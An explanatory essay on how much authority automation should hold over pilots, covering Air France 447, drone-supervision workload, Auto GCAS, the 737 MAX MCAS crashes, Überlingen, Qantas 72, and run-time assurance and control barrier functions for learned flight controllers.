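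The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It went on for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell. The BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to recover by the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its nose still up.

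The co-pilots' failure to understand the fault explains this accident better than declining vigilance does. They had been discussing the weather, had changed course two minutes earlier and responded to the disconnection at once. But the disconnection was far more conspicuous than the bad speed readings that caused it, and no message on the central display identified unreliable airspeed. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. Blocked airspeed sensors had also slowed the airline pilots in Zheng and colleagues' simulator, even though they expected trouble.

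The stall warning then made matters worse. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell too low for the sensors to give valid readings, which happened deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

The BEA's account also shows the loss of practice. It attributed the excessive control inputs to startle, made worse by a lack of practical training in hand-flying at high altitude and by the unfamiliar control mode. Pilots encountered the stall warning briefly when they qualified on the aircraft and not at all in recurrent training. At least on long-haul routes, flying hours are a poor measure of how much a pilot has flown by hand. The captain had logged 346 hours in six months but only 18 landings. The co-pilot in the left seat had logged 204 hours and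 nine landings, and had flown the outward leg to Rio to keep his rating up to date.

One accident cannot show how often a takeover fails. Earlier crews who lost their speed readings in cruise also tended to dismiss the stall warning and did not carry out the emergency manoeuvre, but they kept their aircraft close to the intended path. The BEA considered the Air France crew's surprise normal and expected other crews to react to the first brief stall warning in the same way. The Air France crew had full authority over the aircraft for more than four minutes but could not use it.

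### How many aircraft can one person supervise?

Air France 447 had two pilots for one aircraft. Military planners want one pilot to direct several, as in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Robotics researchers estimate how many vehicles one person can handle, the "fan-out", from how long a vehicle can be left alone and how long each interaction takes:

*fan-out = time left alone ÷ time per interaction + 1*

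If a drone can fly for 60 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 15 seconds, one supervisor can handle 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the supervisor attends to the other four and gets back to it just in time. If each drone also waits 15 seconds because the supervisor is busy or hasn't noticed its request, the wait counts as part of the interaction, and the number falls to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3.

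Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that past proposals ranged from 3 to 8 drones per crewed fighter and that the Air Force's current expectation is unclear. Rearranging the formula shows how long each drone would have to operate on its own.

| Drones per supervisor | Time alone, with 15 s interactions | Time alone, if each drone also waits 15 s |
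|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 s | 60 s |
| 5 | 60 s | 120 s |
| 8 | 105 s | 210 s |

A drone on a quiet transit could easily fly alone for three and a half minutes, but in an air battle that is a very long time to go without new instructions.

Even these figures overstate how many drones one person can supervise. At a fan-out of five, the supervisor is busy every second and has no time to think about the battle as a whole. A fighter pilot also has to fly a jet, and if that takes half of the pilot's attention, he or she can supervise only two drones instead of five. The formula also assumes that requests arrive evenly, but an attack on the formation would trigger them all at once. If four drones are under fire and each decision takes 15 seconds, the last drone waits 45 seconds, and a missile could hit it in that time. The fan-out is therefore best read as an upper limit for routine work.

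Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, said at a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators. He warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. This was his judgement, not a test result, but because he helps to buy these aircraft, it suggests that the Air Force does not think it has solved the workload problem.

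Cropsey proposes making a complex battle simple for the user, as a phone hides its electronics behind a touchscreen. Simpler controls would shorten each interaction and so raise the fan-out. They could also hide the information a pilot needs to spot a mistake. Phone users rarely have to work out why a phone has misjudged something, but a pilot may have to do this for an aircraft within 15 seconds, before it fires a weapon.

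### What has helped in experiments

One remedy is to keep the person doing part of the task. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), thirty people shared a simulated control task with a computer in several different ways. Having the computer carry out the chosen actions helped performance most in normal operation, but when the automation failed, people recovered less well if they hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves.

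In 2025, Neogi and colleagues reported a Penn State study of which member of a team should do the checking. It modelled a drone delivery service making 60 flights in a day, with one failing battery for the team to find. The researchers varied who had which information and when the checks took place. No arrangement caught every fault without false alarms. Checking also added work, and agents put it off when they were busy. In real operations, a postponed check usually goes unnoticed because most of the time nothing is wrong. The study was a computer simulation with no human participants, so it can show where the information has to go but not whether a tired person would use it.

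Neogi and colleagues also describe software that a team from Collins Aerospace and its partners developed to try to improve alerts. It learned how large a disagreement between position sensors had to be before a pilot wanted an alert during a landing. The software raised fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of the flight. But the team used a script to simulate the pilot's responses, and measured the alerts rather than anyone's ability to take over.

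Some obvious remedies have done little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do a similar flying task alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no measurable difference to either kind of error, although the "co-pilots" also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Telling students that they had to verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Students who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

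Mosier and colleagues made pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis of the results, so it may just mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

Practice is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them time in a simulator. Frequent practice can make a response automatic enough to give the operator time to work out what is wrong. But no one can simulate an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training to cover general strategies as well as set responses. The Air France crew's experience supports her view. They had practised for unreliable airspeed a few months earlier,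 but without the many failure messages they met over the Atlantic, and they did not connect the situation with their training.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's criticism to the remedies, and argue that training, procedures and design can add to the problems they are supposed to solve. For example, the BEA warned that procedures can become too numerous or too detailed for crews to use in an emergency.

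### When a veto is usable

Pilots can save aircraft when automation cannot. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and over 45% of those malfunctions had no checklist or procedure. The analysis covered only successful interventions, so it doesn't show how often pilots fail. It is still a good reason to keep a capable person involved, especially for situations the designers did not foresee.

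Neogi and colleagues count a pilot as a safeguard against a given failure only if the pilot has enough time to respond, enough awareness of the situation and skills that have not decayed. A pilot with a veto needs the same things. The time has to be measured after subtracting the pilot's other demands, and on a bad day rather than an average one. If a drone notifies the pilot of a strike and allows 30 seconds for a veto, but the pilot is busy with three other drones for 45 seconds, the strike goes ahead before the pilot has looked at it. If the drone needed the pilot's consent instead, it would at least hold its fire until the pilot gave it.

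The pilot also needs some basis for disagreeing. Bainbridge's objection is strongest when a person repeats the computer's work, such as checking the timing of a decoy pattern, and much weaker when the person knows something the software doesn't. A pilot who has just heard on the radio that a friendly aircraft has strayed into the area has an excellent reason to stop a shot without needing to follow the software's reasoning. Designers would do better to reserve vetoes for decisions of that kind than to attach one to every action.

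Evaluators could measure whether the veto works by having operational pilots supervise the system at its full workload for long enough to get used to its being right, then introducing errors without notice and counting how many the pilots stop in time. Skitka's first group of students, who had to press a button before anything happened, rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions. Trained pilots with more at stake may do much better, but designers should not assume so. If pilots can't stop enough of the errors, a cancel button adds very little safety. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge advised building a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and not building the system at all if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

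## When pilot and machine disagree, which should prevail?

The US Air Force already automates its response to one failure that develops within seconds. Auto GCAS, the ground-collision system that rescued the unconscious F-16 student, can also take control from a pilot who is awake and trying to fly. The Air Force began installing it in 2014, so it has a long record. Airliners have systems with similar powers, and accident investigators have documented what happens when those systems intervene wrongly or when a crew overrides a correct intervention.

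### How Auto GCAS takes control

*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012), an account from the Air Force's test wing at Edwards, describes how the F-16 version works. The sequence below includes details from later sources.

1. The software continually predicts the jet's path. To find the last safe moment, it has to work out where the jet would go if the recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a profile of the terrain, which it builds from elevation data stored on board. GPS gives the jet's position on the map.
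3. Two chevrons on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows, so an alert pilot can pull up first.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over.
5. It rolls the jet abruptly upright.
6. It pulls up at about 5 g until the jet is sure to clear the ground.
7. It hands control back to the pilot.

The jet has to roll upright before pulling up because a wing's lift acts towards its upper side, which faces the ground when the jet is upside down. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot flying on instruments over Alaska let the jet roll to 135 degrees, partly upside down, while concentrating on a display. Pulling back from there would have steepened the dive. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 mph. The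 recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.

The F-16 also has a button that pilots can press to start an automatic recovery if they realise they have lost track of which way is up. However, many disoriented pilots don't realise it, and unconscious pilots can't press the button.

Other aircraft divide the work differently. The F-22's software protects a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, instead of following the terrain. The US Navy's system for older F/A-18 Hornets gives visual and audible warnings when a crash is nearly imminent, and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) explains that the system can't change engine power during the recovery because those jets have manual throttles.

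### Why preventing the crash comes third

Airman Magazine lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, so it must not lose control of the jet or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level flying, ground attack, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

That order makes sense for a safety system because jets so rarely need saving. Fabara reports 34 ground-collision accidents in Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, fewer than three a year. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 sorties a year, and three of them would end in a ground collision without a collision-avoidance system. If the system activates wrongly on one sortie in a thousand, pilots will experience 200 nuisance activations for every three rescues. Any of those 200 could spoil an attack or make the jet hit a wingman.

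Pilots can also switch off an automatic ground collision avoidance system if they find it a nuisance. If the system could recover 98% of jets that would otherwise crash, but a third of pilots flew with it off, it would save only about 65% of them. A system that recovered 90% and stayed on would save more. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) therefore ranks preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft.

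The designers had to find out when a pilot would stop regarding the system's help as interference. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and began the recovery by hand when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which helped to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The designers measured the time between the point at which a recovery was no longer a nuisance and the last point at which the jet's hardest recovery would still clear the ground. The system has to act within this interval, which they called the "nuisance budget".

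Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Time is a better measure because a jet flying level at 100 metres may be safe, while one diving steeply through 1,000 metres may have almost no time left. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), the designers intended the system to act when the jet was within 1.5 seconds of the point of no return.

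### Saves and losses

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. In April 2022, The Aviationist reported a higher total of 15 aircraft, made up of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

The totals depend partly on what counts as a save. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counts only the one over Alaska. In a 2016 incident over the Gulf of Mexico, the pilot heard an alert at 1,540 feet and recovered by hand at 1,430. The pilot might well have died without the alert, but the incident supports giving pilots good warnings rather than letting the machine take control. Lockheed Martin also told Popular Science that it lacked the data to analyse the F-22 incidents the way it analyses F-16 incidents.

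Even by the lowest count, Auto GCAS has an impressive record. In 2012, the Air Force projected that it would save ten people over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and by the laboratory's count it has already saved more. The testers had reason to expect it to work, since it had performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in development without a failure. The often-quoted figure of 98% is the designers' estimate of the share of past ground collisions the system would have prevented, not a rate observed in service.

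Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which the Air Force Research Laboratory says account for about 24% of F-16 losses. The laboratory has tested a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft, but jets lacked a suitable fast, encrypted data link for sharing their positions.

Auto GCAS also can't save a jet that doesn't carry it. The system pulled its first pilot out of a steep strafing attack in 2014. Another pilot, LaCourse, died the same month, when the Air Force had only just begun fitting it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2022, about a third of the Air Force's F-16s still didn't have it. The Navy has been slower. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes budget documents in which the Navy admits that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. Two aircrew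 died in October 2024 when an EA-18G Growler, an electronic-warfare version of the jet, hit terrain near Mount Rainier. The Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on its Growlers and Super Hornets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS also depends on data about the jet's position. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* describes a fatal night flight over Michigan in December 2020. The F-16's GPS degraded shortly after take-off, and the pilot decided to realign his navigation system in flight. The crash provides little evidence about Auto GCAS itself, but a similar fault could distract a pilot and deprive Auto GCAS of position data at the same moment.

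### Why the testers gave up the permanent override

Fighter pilots were among the early opponents of Auto GCAS, according to Mark Skoog of NASA, who worked on the system for decades (Space Daily, *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue*). Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the team that first flew the system on an experimental F-16 let them override it at any time. The pilot could move the stick during a recovery and change what the jet did.

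The team changed its mind after the tests. In an entry on Auto GCAS by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, Skoog explains that even a slight override in the wrong direction took the jet below its minimum height. A 0.3-second override could make the jet lose hundreds of feet. In the example dive at 150 metres per second, pausing the recovery for that long would lose 45 metres, or about 150 feet. A push the wrong way loses more height because the autopilot then has to undo the push.

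The late trigger made a permanent override dangerous. Designers can wait another second and a half to avoid nuisance activations, or leave that time as a margin for the pilot to interfere with the recovery, but they can't do both. The pilots who most need a rescue are also the most likely to move the stick the wrong way, because many of them are disoriented.

The testers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, within the limits of the wing. The pilot can also end the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force. These details come from Skoog's account of the test programme and may differ on jets in service. But Fabara also states that an F-16 pilot can end a recovery at any time, and Lyons and colleagues state that pilots can turn the system off during operations.

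The pilot can still override the system, but only deliberately. A twitch or a confused correction no longer changes the recovery, but a pilot who is sure that the system is wrong can stop it in one movement. A disoriented pilot could also be sure and mistaken. The designers accepted that risk so that the pilot could stop the recovery if the map or position were wrong.

### What test pilots trusted

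Lyons and colleagues studied why pilots accepted a system that takes control of their aircraft. They first surveyed test pilots online and based their interview questions on the answers. Two to four interviewers then spoke to each of 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards for 20 minutes to an hour. The researchers transcribed the recordings and looked for common themes.

Avoiding false alarms mattered most to the pilots. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because the chevrons helped them anticipate its actions. The recovery was familiar, since pilots train to avoid hitting the ground with the same wings-level 5 g pull-up. A pilot who recognises the manoeuvre can tell a rescue from a loss of control.

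These pilots were more likely to favour Auto GCAS than a squadron pilot meeting it for the first time, because they had extensive experience of it and Skoog co-wrote the study. The interviews recorded opinions, so they can't show how often pilots in operational squadrons leave the system on.

Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might trust the system too much. They might fly more aggressively if they believed it would always save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could safely go. The designers had assumed that pilots would not change how they flew. If pilots take more risks, some saves will be from dives that would not have happened without the system, so the count of saves will overstate its benefit.

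### A machine that kept acting on one bad sensor

The case for letting software overrule the pilot was much weaker on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its large engines sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in those conditions by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

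On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report from Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps. The captain corrected it with the trim switches on his control column, which stopped MCAS, but it started again five seconds after he released them because the sensor still showed a dangerous angle. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the co-pilot, whose corrections were shorter. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

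The captain could override each command, but MCAS could repeat it without limit, so he had to keep making the same correction. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that protection for MCAS. The crew could have disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches, as a different crew had done the day before when the same aircraft had the same fault. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the Lion Air crew were also dealing with a stick shaker (a vibrating stall warning) and conflicting speed readings. The KNKT also blamed faulty maintenance and poor coordination between the pilots.

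Pilots who switch off an automated system may still be unable to undo what it has already done, as the loss of a second aircraft showed. On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after take-off. Boeing and the US regulator had already told airlines how to respond, and the crew did disconnect the electric trim. But MCAS had already trimmed the nose down, and the aircraft was flying so fast, with its engines still at take-off power, that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The flight data indicate that the crew then switched the electric trim back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. US investigators later complained that the Ethiopian final report gave too little weight to the crew's handling of the speed.

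The MAX returned to service with changes that addressed these weaknesses. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

### A crew that followed the controller

The machine was right when two aircraft converged over the German town of Überlingen on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. The only controller working the sector, in Zurich, was covering two workstations, and technicians had taken part of the radar and telephone systems out of service. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

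Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. According to the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, but the crew continued down, and the controller repeated his instruction. The freighter's crew followed TCAS. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first order to climb, killing all 71 people on board.

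The TCAS units on two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The controller was not part of that exchange. His instruction would have worked if the freighter had stayed level, but he couldn't see that TCAS had already directed it to descend. Both crews could have followed TCAS safely, but the aircraft ended up on the same path because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

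The BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to the controller. The crew therefore had official support for obeying the controller, and it would be unfair to treat their choice as simple disobedience. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots should follow a TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

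A clear rule still works only if the crew follows it, and the European radar recordings suggest that many crews are slow to do so. Airbus has since offered an autopilot mode that flies the advisory by itself, so the maneuver no longer depends on a quick response from the crew. The pilots can still disconnect the autopilot.

### A limit that acted on false data

The flight computers of an Airbus A330 normally stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wing stalls. On 7 October 2008, that protection pushed the nose of Qantas flight 72 down over the Indian Ocean when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling.

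The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the fault to one of three units that supply the computers with data about the aircraft's motion through the air. The unit began to send brief false spikes, some showing a very high angle of attack. The computers were supposed to filter these out by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if another spike was present when that period ended, the false value got through.

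The computers pushed the nose down to about 8 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It lost about 200 metres before he recovered it, and it pitched down again less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

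MCAS lacked independent sensing. The A330 had three data units, but all three fed computers with the same flawed filter, so the two good units couldn't prevent the dive. The bureau found only this one case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The protection could easily have prevented more accidents than it caused in that time, though nobody can count the stalls it prevented.

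### Limits a pilot can and cannot exceed

The A330 protection is a *hard limit*, which the pilot cannot exceed while the normal control mode is working. The computers also limit the aircraft to 67 degrees of bank and 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing chose *soft limits* for its 777. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who turns it hard enough can bank further.

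Hard limits help most in a sudden escape manoeuvre. A pilot about to hit a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the best climb the wing can give, without having to judge where the stall begins, which is hard to do when startled. With soft limits, the pilot has to judge how far to pull, and may stop too soon or go too far.

The case for soft limits is that the best response sometimes requires exceeding them. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 rolled out of control over the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, permanently bending the wings, and landed safely. A 2.5 g limit might have left them without enough height to recover. Supporters of hard limits can reply that a 67-degree bank limit would probably have kept the aircraft from rolling over.

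False data is a stronger argument against hard limits, since a pilot who can see that the aircraft is flying normally can override a soft limit but not a hard one. Designers can reduce the problem by having the system remove a hard limit when the sensors disagree, but this can leave the crew without protection when they need it. The crew of Air France 447 lost their stall protection just as they began to need it.

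Auto GCAS combines the two approaches. During a recovery it sets a hard limit on roll and yaw, but the pilot can end that limit at once with a definite action. The Qantas captain had no single control to turn off the A330's protection in the same way. An off switch within the pilot's reach seems worth the small risk of misuse when a system can put an aircraft into a dive.

### When the machine should prevail

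The table compares the systems on five features that help to explain why some of them deserved their authority.

| | Auto GCAS | TCAS | Original MCAS | A330 stall protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Miss the ground | Miss another aircraft | Change the handling at high angles | Prevent a stall |
| Sensing | GPS and a stored map | Signals between the aircraft | One sensor | Three units, one flawed filter |
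| Length of action | Seconds | Usually under a minute | Repeated without limit | Seconds, but could recur |
| False activations | Very rare by design | More common, but the pilot flies the response | Continual after a sensor failure | One known dive in 28 million hours |
| Pilots' knowledge | Training and a visual cue | Training, but conflicting rules in 2002 | None before the first crash | Training, but not for this fault |

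The machine should prevail over the pilot only if its task is narrow and its sensing is good. The task has to be narrow enough that the right action hardly depends on anything the pilot knows, as with avoiding the ground. Preventing a stall is nearly as clear a case, but only if the wing really is close to stalling. The machine should therefore check its evidence against a source that would not fail in the same way, and the software that compares the sensors needs the same kind of check. If the evidence conflicts, the safest default is usually to warn the pilot and leave the controls alone.

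An automatic system that acts late gives the pilot as much time as possible to solve the problem first, and one that acts briefly limits the damage if it is wrong. MCAS did not act briefly, because it kept reactivating. False activations must also be rare compared with real emergencies, or the system will do more harm than good and pilots will turn it off. Pilots need to know that the system exists, what its intervention feels like and how to stop it. That knowledge can't compensate for bad sensing, as the Ethiopian crash showed, but lacking it made the Lion Air crew's task much harder.

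When all of these conditions hold, the machine should override ordinary control inputs and yield only to a deliberate command to stop. Otherwise, it should warn or advise. Engineers have generalized part of this pattern into a method called run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor corrects a more complex controller near a safety limit.

One civil system, Garmin's Autoland, takes over for much longer. It is designed for light aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated, and it chooses an airport, flies there and lands. In its first real emergency, a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure near Denver and the system engaged automatically. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let Autoland finish the flight because they faced cloud, mountains and ice.

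A long intervention is easier to justify here because the pilots had time to consider the situation and chose to leave the machine in charge. It also requires the software to handle far more than a pull-up, including weather, other traffic and a runway. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that this remains the only recorded real-world activation. One activation is too few to establish how often the system would land safely or engage unnecessarily.

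## Can software limits stand in for a human decision?

Auto GCAS monitors a human pilot, but run-time assurance can also monitor an AI controller and replace or correct any command that would break a safety limit. Supporters hope this makes the controller safe to use even if nobody fully understands it. Some also argue that people keep their authority because they choose the limits.

### Why engineers can't check a learned controller line by line

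An engineer can find the line in ordinary flight software that lowers the nose when the aircraft flies too slowly, and compare it with the requirement. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no such line. During training, it controls a simulated aircraft thousands or millions of times while an algorithm adjusts its numerical weights to favour commands that earn a high score. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that such networks usually have two to six layers of 32 to 512 units. The largest of these has more than a million weights, and engineers can't read a rule about speed or height from any one of them.

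Once trained, the network usually stays fixed and returns the same command for the same input. But there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and a good response to one is little evidence of how the network will respond to an input unlike any in training. Mathematicians can prove some properties of neural networks, but only for small problems and short periods, and Hobbs and colleagues consider such proofs impractical for complex spacecraft control. Flight testing can't provide enough evidence either. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to accumulate that many hours.

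### Monitor, switch and backup

An earlier tutorial with the same lead author, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describes an arrangement that works without any proof about the network. It consists of the learned controller, a monitor, a switching rule and a backup controller that engineers can verify. In one version, the system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

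1. The learned controller requests a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre.
4. If the simulated backup stays within the limits and ends in a state the aircraft can safely hold, such as circling in clear airspace, the switching rule passes the command on.
5. Otherwise, the aircraft flies the backup.

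The monitor accepts a command only after confirming that the aircraft will still have an escape route afterwards. If the next command fails this check, the aircraft can take the escape route found in the previous check. This holds for any command the network issues, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof.

The monitor has to simulate the backup because an aircraft can be within its limits yet already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

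Engineers still have to check the monitor and the backup, but this is much easier than checking the network because these parts only have to keep the aircraft within its limits, not find a target or win a fight. However, the proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft and fails if the real aircraft behaves too differently. The tutorial also warns that run-time assurance adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for a cyberattack. It advises against using it if a simple controller could do the job.

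Switching between the AI and the backup can also be abrupt. If the system returns control to the AI as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth while the aircraft is near a limit. Designers can make the backup keep control until the aircraft is clear, as Auto GCAS does, or correct the AI's commands gradually.

### A limit that tightens with distance

A *control barrier function* is a way to correct commands gradually. The designer defines a safety margin, *h*, which must stay at or above zero, and requires that:

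*rate of change of h ≥ −α × h*

The constant α sets how fast the margin may shrink, as a fraction of what is left. If α is 0.1 per second, a margin of 1,000 metres may shrink at up to 100 metres per second, and a margin of 100 metres at up to 10. When the margin is zero, it may not shrink at all, so an aircraft that starts on the safe side of the limit never crosses it.

The AI may request a command that breaks this rule. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem:

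*minimise |command − requested command|², using only commands that satisfy the rule*

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested. If the request already satisfies the rule, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two aircraft must stay 150 metres apart. The margin is the distance between them minus 150 metres, and it shrinks at the speed at which they approach each other. With α at 0.1 per second, the rule becomes:

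*closing speed ≤ 0.1 × (distance − 150)*

When the aircraft are 1,500 metres apart, they may close at up to 0.1 × 1,350 = 135 metres per second, but at 600 metres the limit falls to 45. If the AI requests a closing speed of 100 metres per second, the filter does nothing until the aircraft are 1,150 metres apart, then steadily reduces the speed. The limit is proportional to α, so raising α from 0.1 to 1 would let the aircraft close at 450 metres per second when 600 metres apart.

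This simple version assumes that the aircraft can change speed instantly. If they can reduce their closing speed by only 5 metres per second each second, the highest speed from which they can stop closing within the margin is √(2 × 5 × margin).

| Distance | Margin | Speed the rule permits | Highest speed from which they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 1,350 m | 135 m/s | 116 m/s |
| 900 m | 750 m | 75 m/s | 87 m/s |
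| 600 m | 450 m | 45 m/s | 67 m/s |
| 150 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

At 1,500 metres the rule is too permissive. Stopping from 135 metres per second takes about 1,820 metres, and the aircraft have only 1,350. The designer has to make the margin depend on speed as well as distance, so that it reaches zero while the aircraft can still stop.

The example also assumes perfect knowledge of both positions. If each position could be wrong by 50 metres, the aircraft might be 100 metres closer than they appear. Adding those 100 metres to the minimum distance cuts the permitted closing speed at 600 metres from 45 to 35 metres per second. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, extended the theory to systems whose real behaviour differs somewhat from the model. But a filter on one aircraft can't control the other, so if the other aircraft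 approaches at 60 metres per second, the filter has to make its own aircraft retreat at 15 to keep the closing speed at 45.

### Tests on a fighter and a satellite

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first use of a barrier-function method on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They tested it with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A, a modified F-16, over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI, flew the jet and tried to break the software's limits.

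The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. It does not search for the permitted command closest to the pilot's.

| Limit | What the pilot tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulling hard on the stick | Overshoots of a fraction of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushing through the ceiling, then the floor | No violation, but mild bouncing near the limits |
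| A boundary on the map | Flying at it, then rolling towards it | The jet turned and flew alongside it |
| Boundary, floor and load together | Repeated attempts over ten minutes | Boundary and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. They attribute the overshoots to their simplified model of how the jet responds to a command for more g, and suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The bouncing is harder to remove, because a firmer filter would hold the jet steadier but take more control away from the pilot, which they chose not to do. In some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly, which the filter was not designed to prevent.

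A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good test of the filter, because the method doesn't depend on where the commands come from. But an AI may change its commands faster than a pilot can, and 14 tests is a small sample. A filter that failed one time in ten would still pass all 14 about 23% of the time. Singletary is also chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be valuable.

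Hobbs and colleagues tested a learned neural network controller in flight on a small satellite in low Earth orbit. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, it turned the sensor more than 30 degrees from the target but kept to the Sun limit. Later ground simulations from the same starting conditions closely matched the flight.

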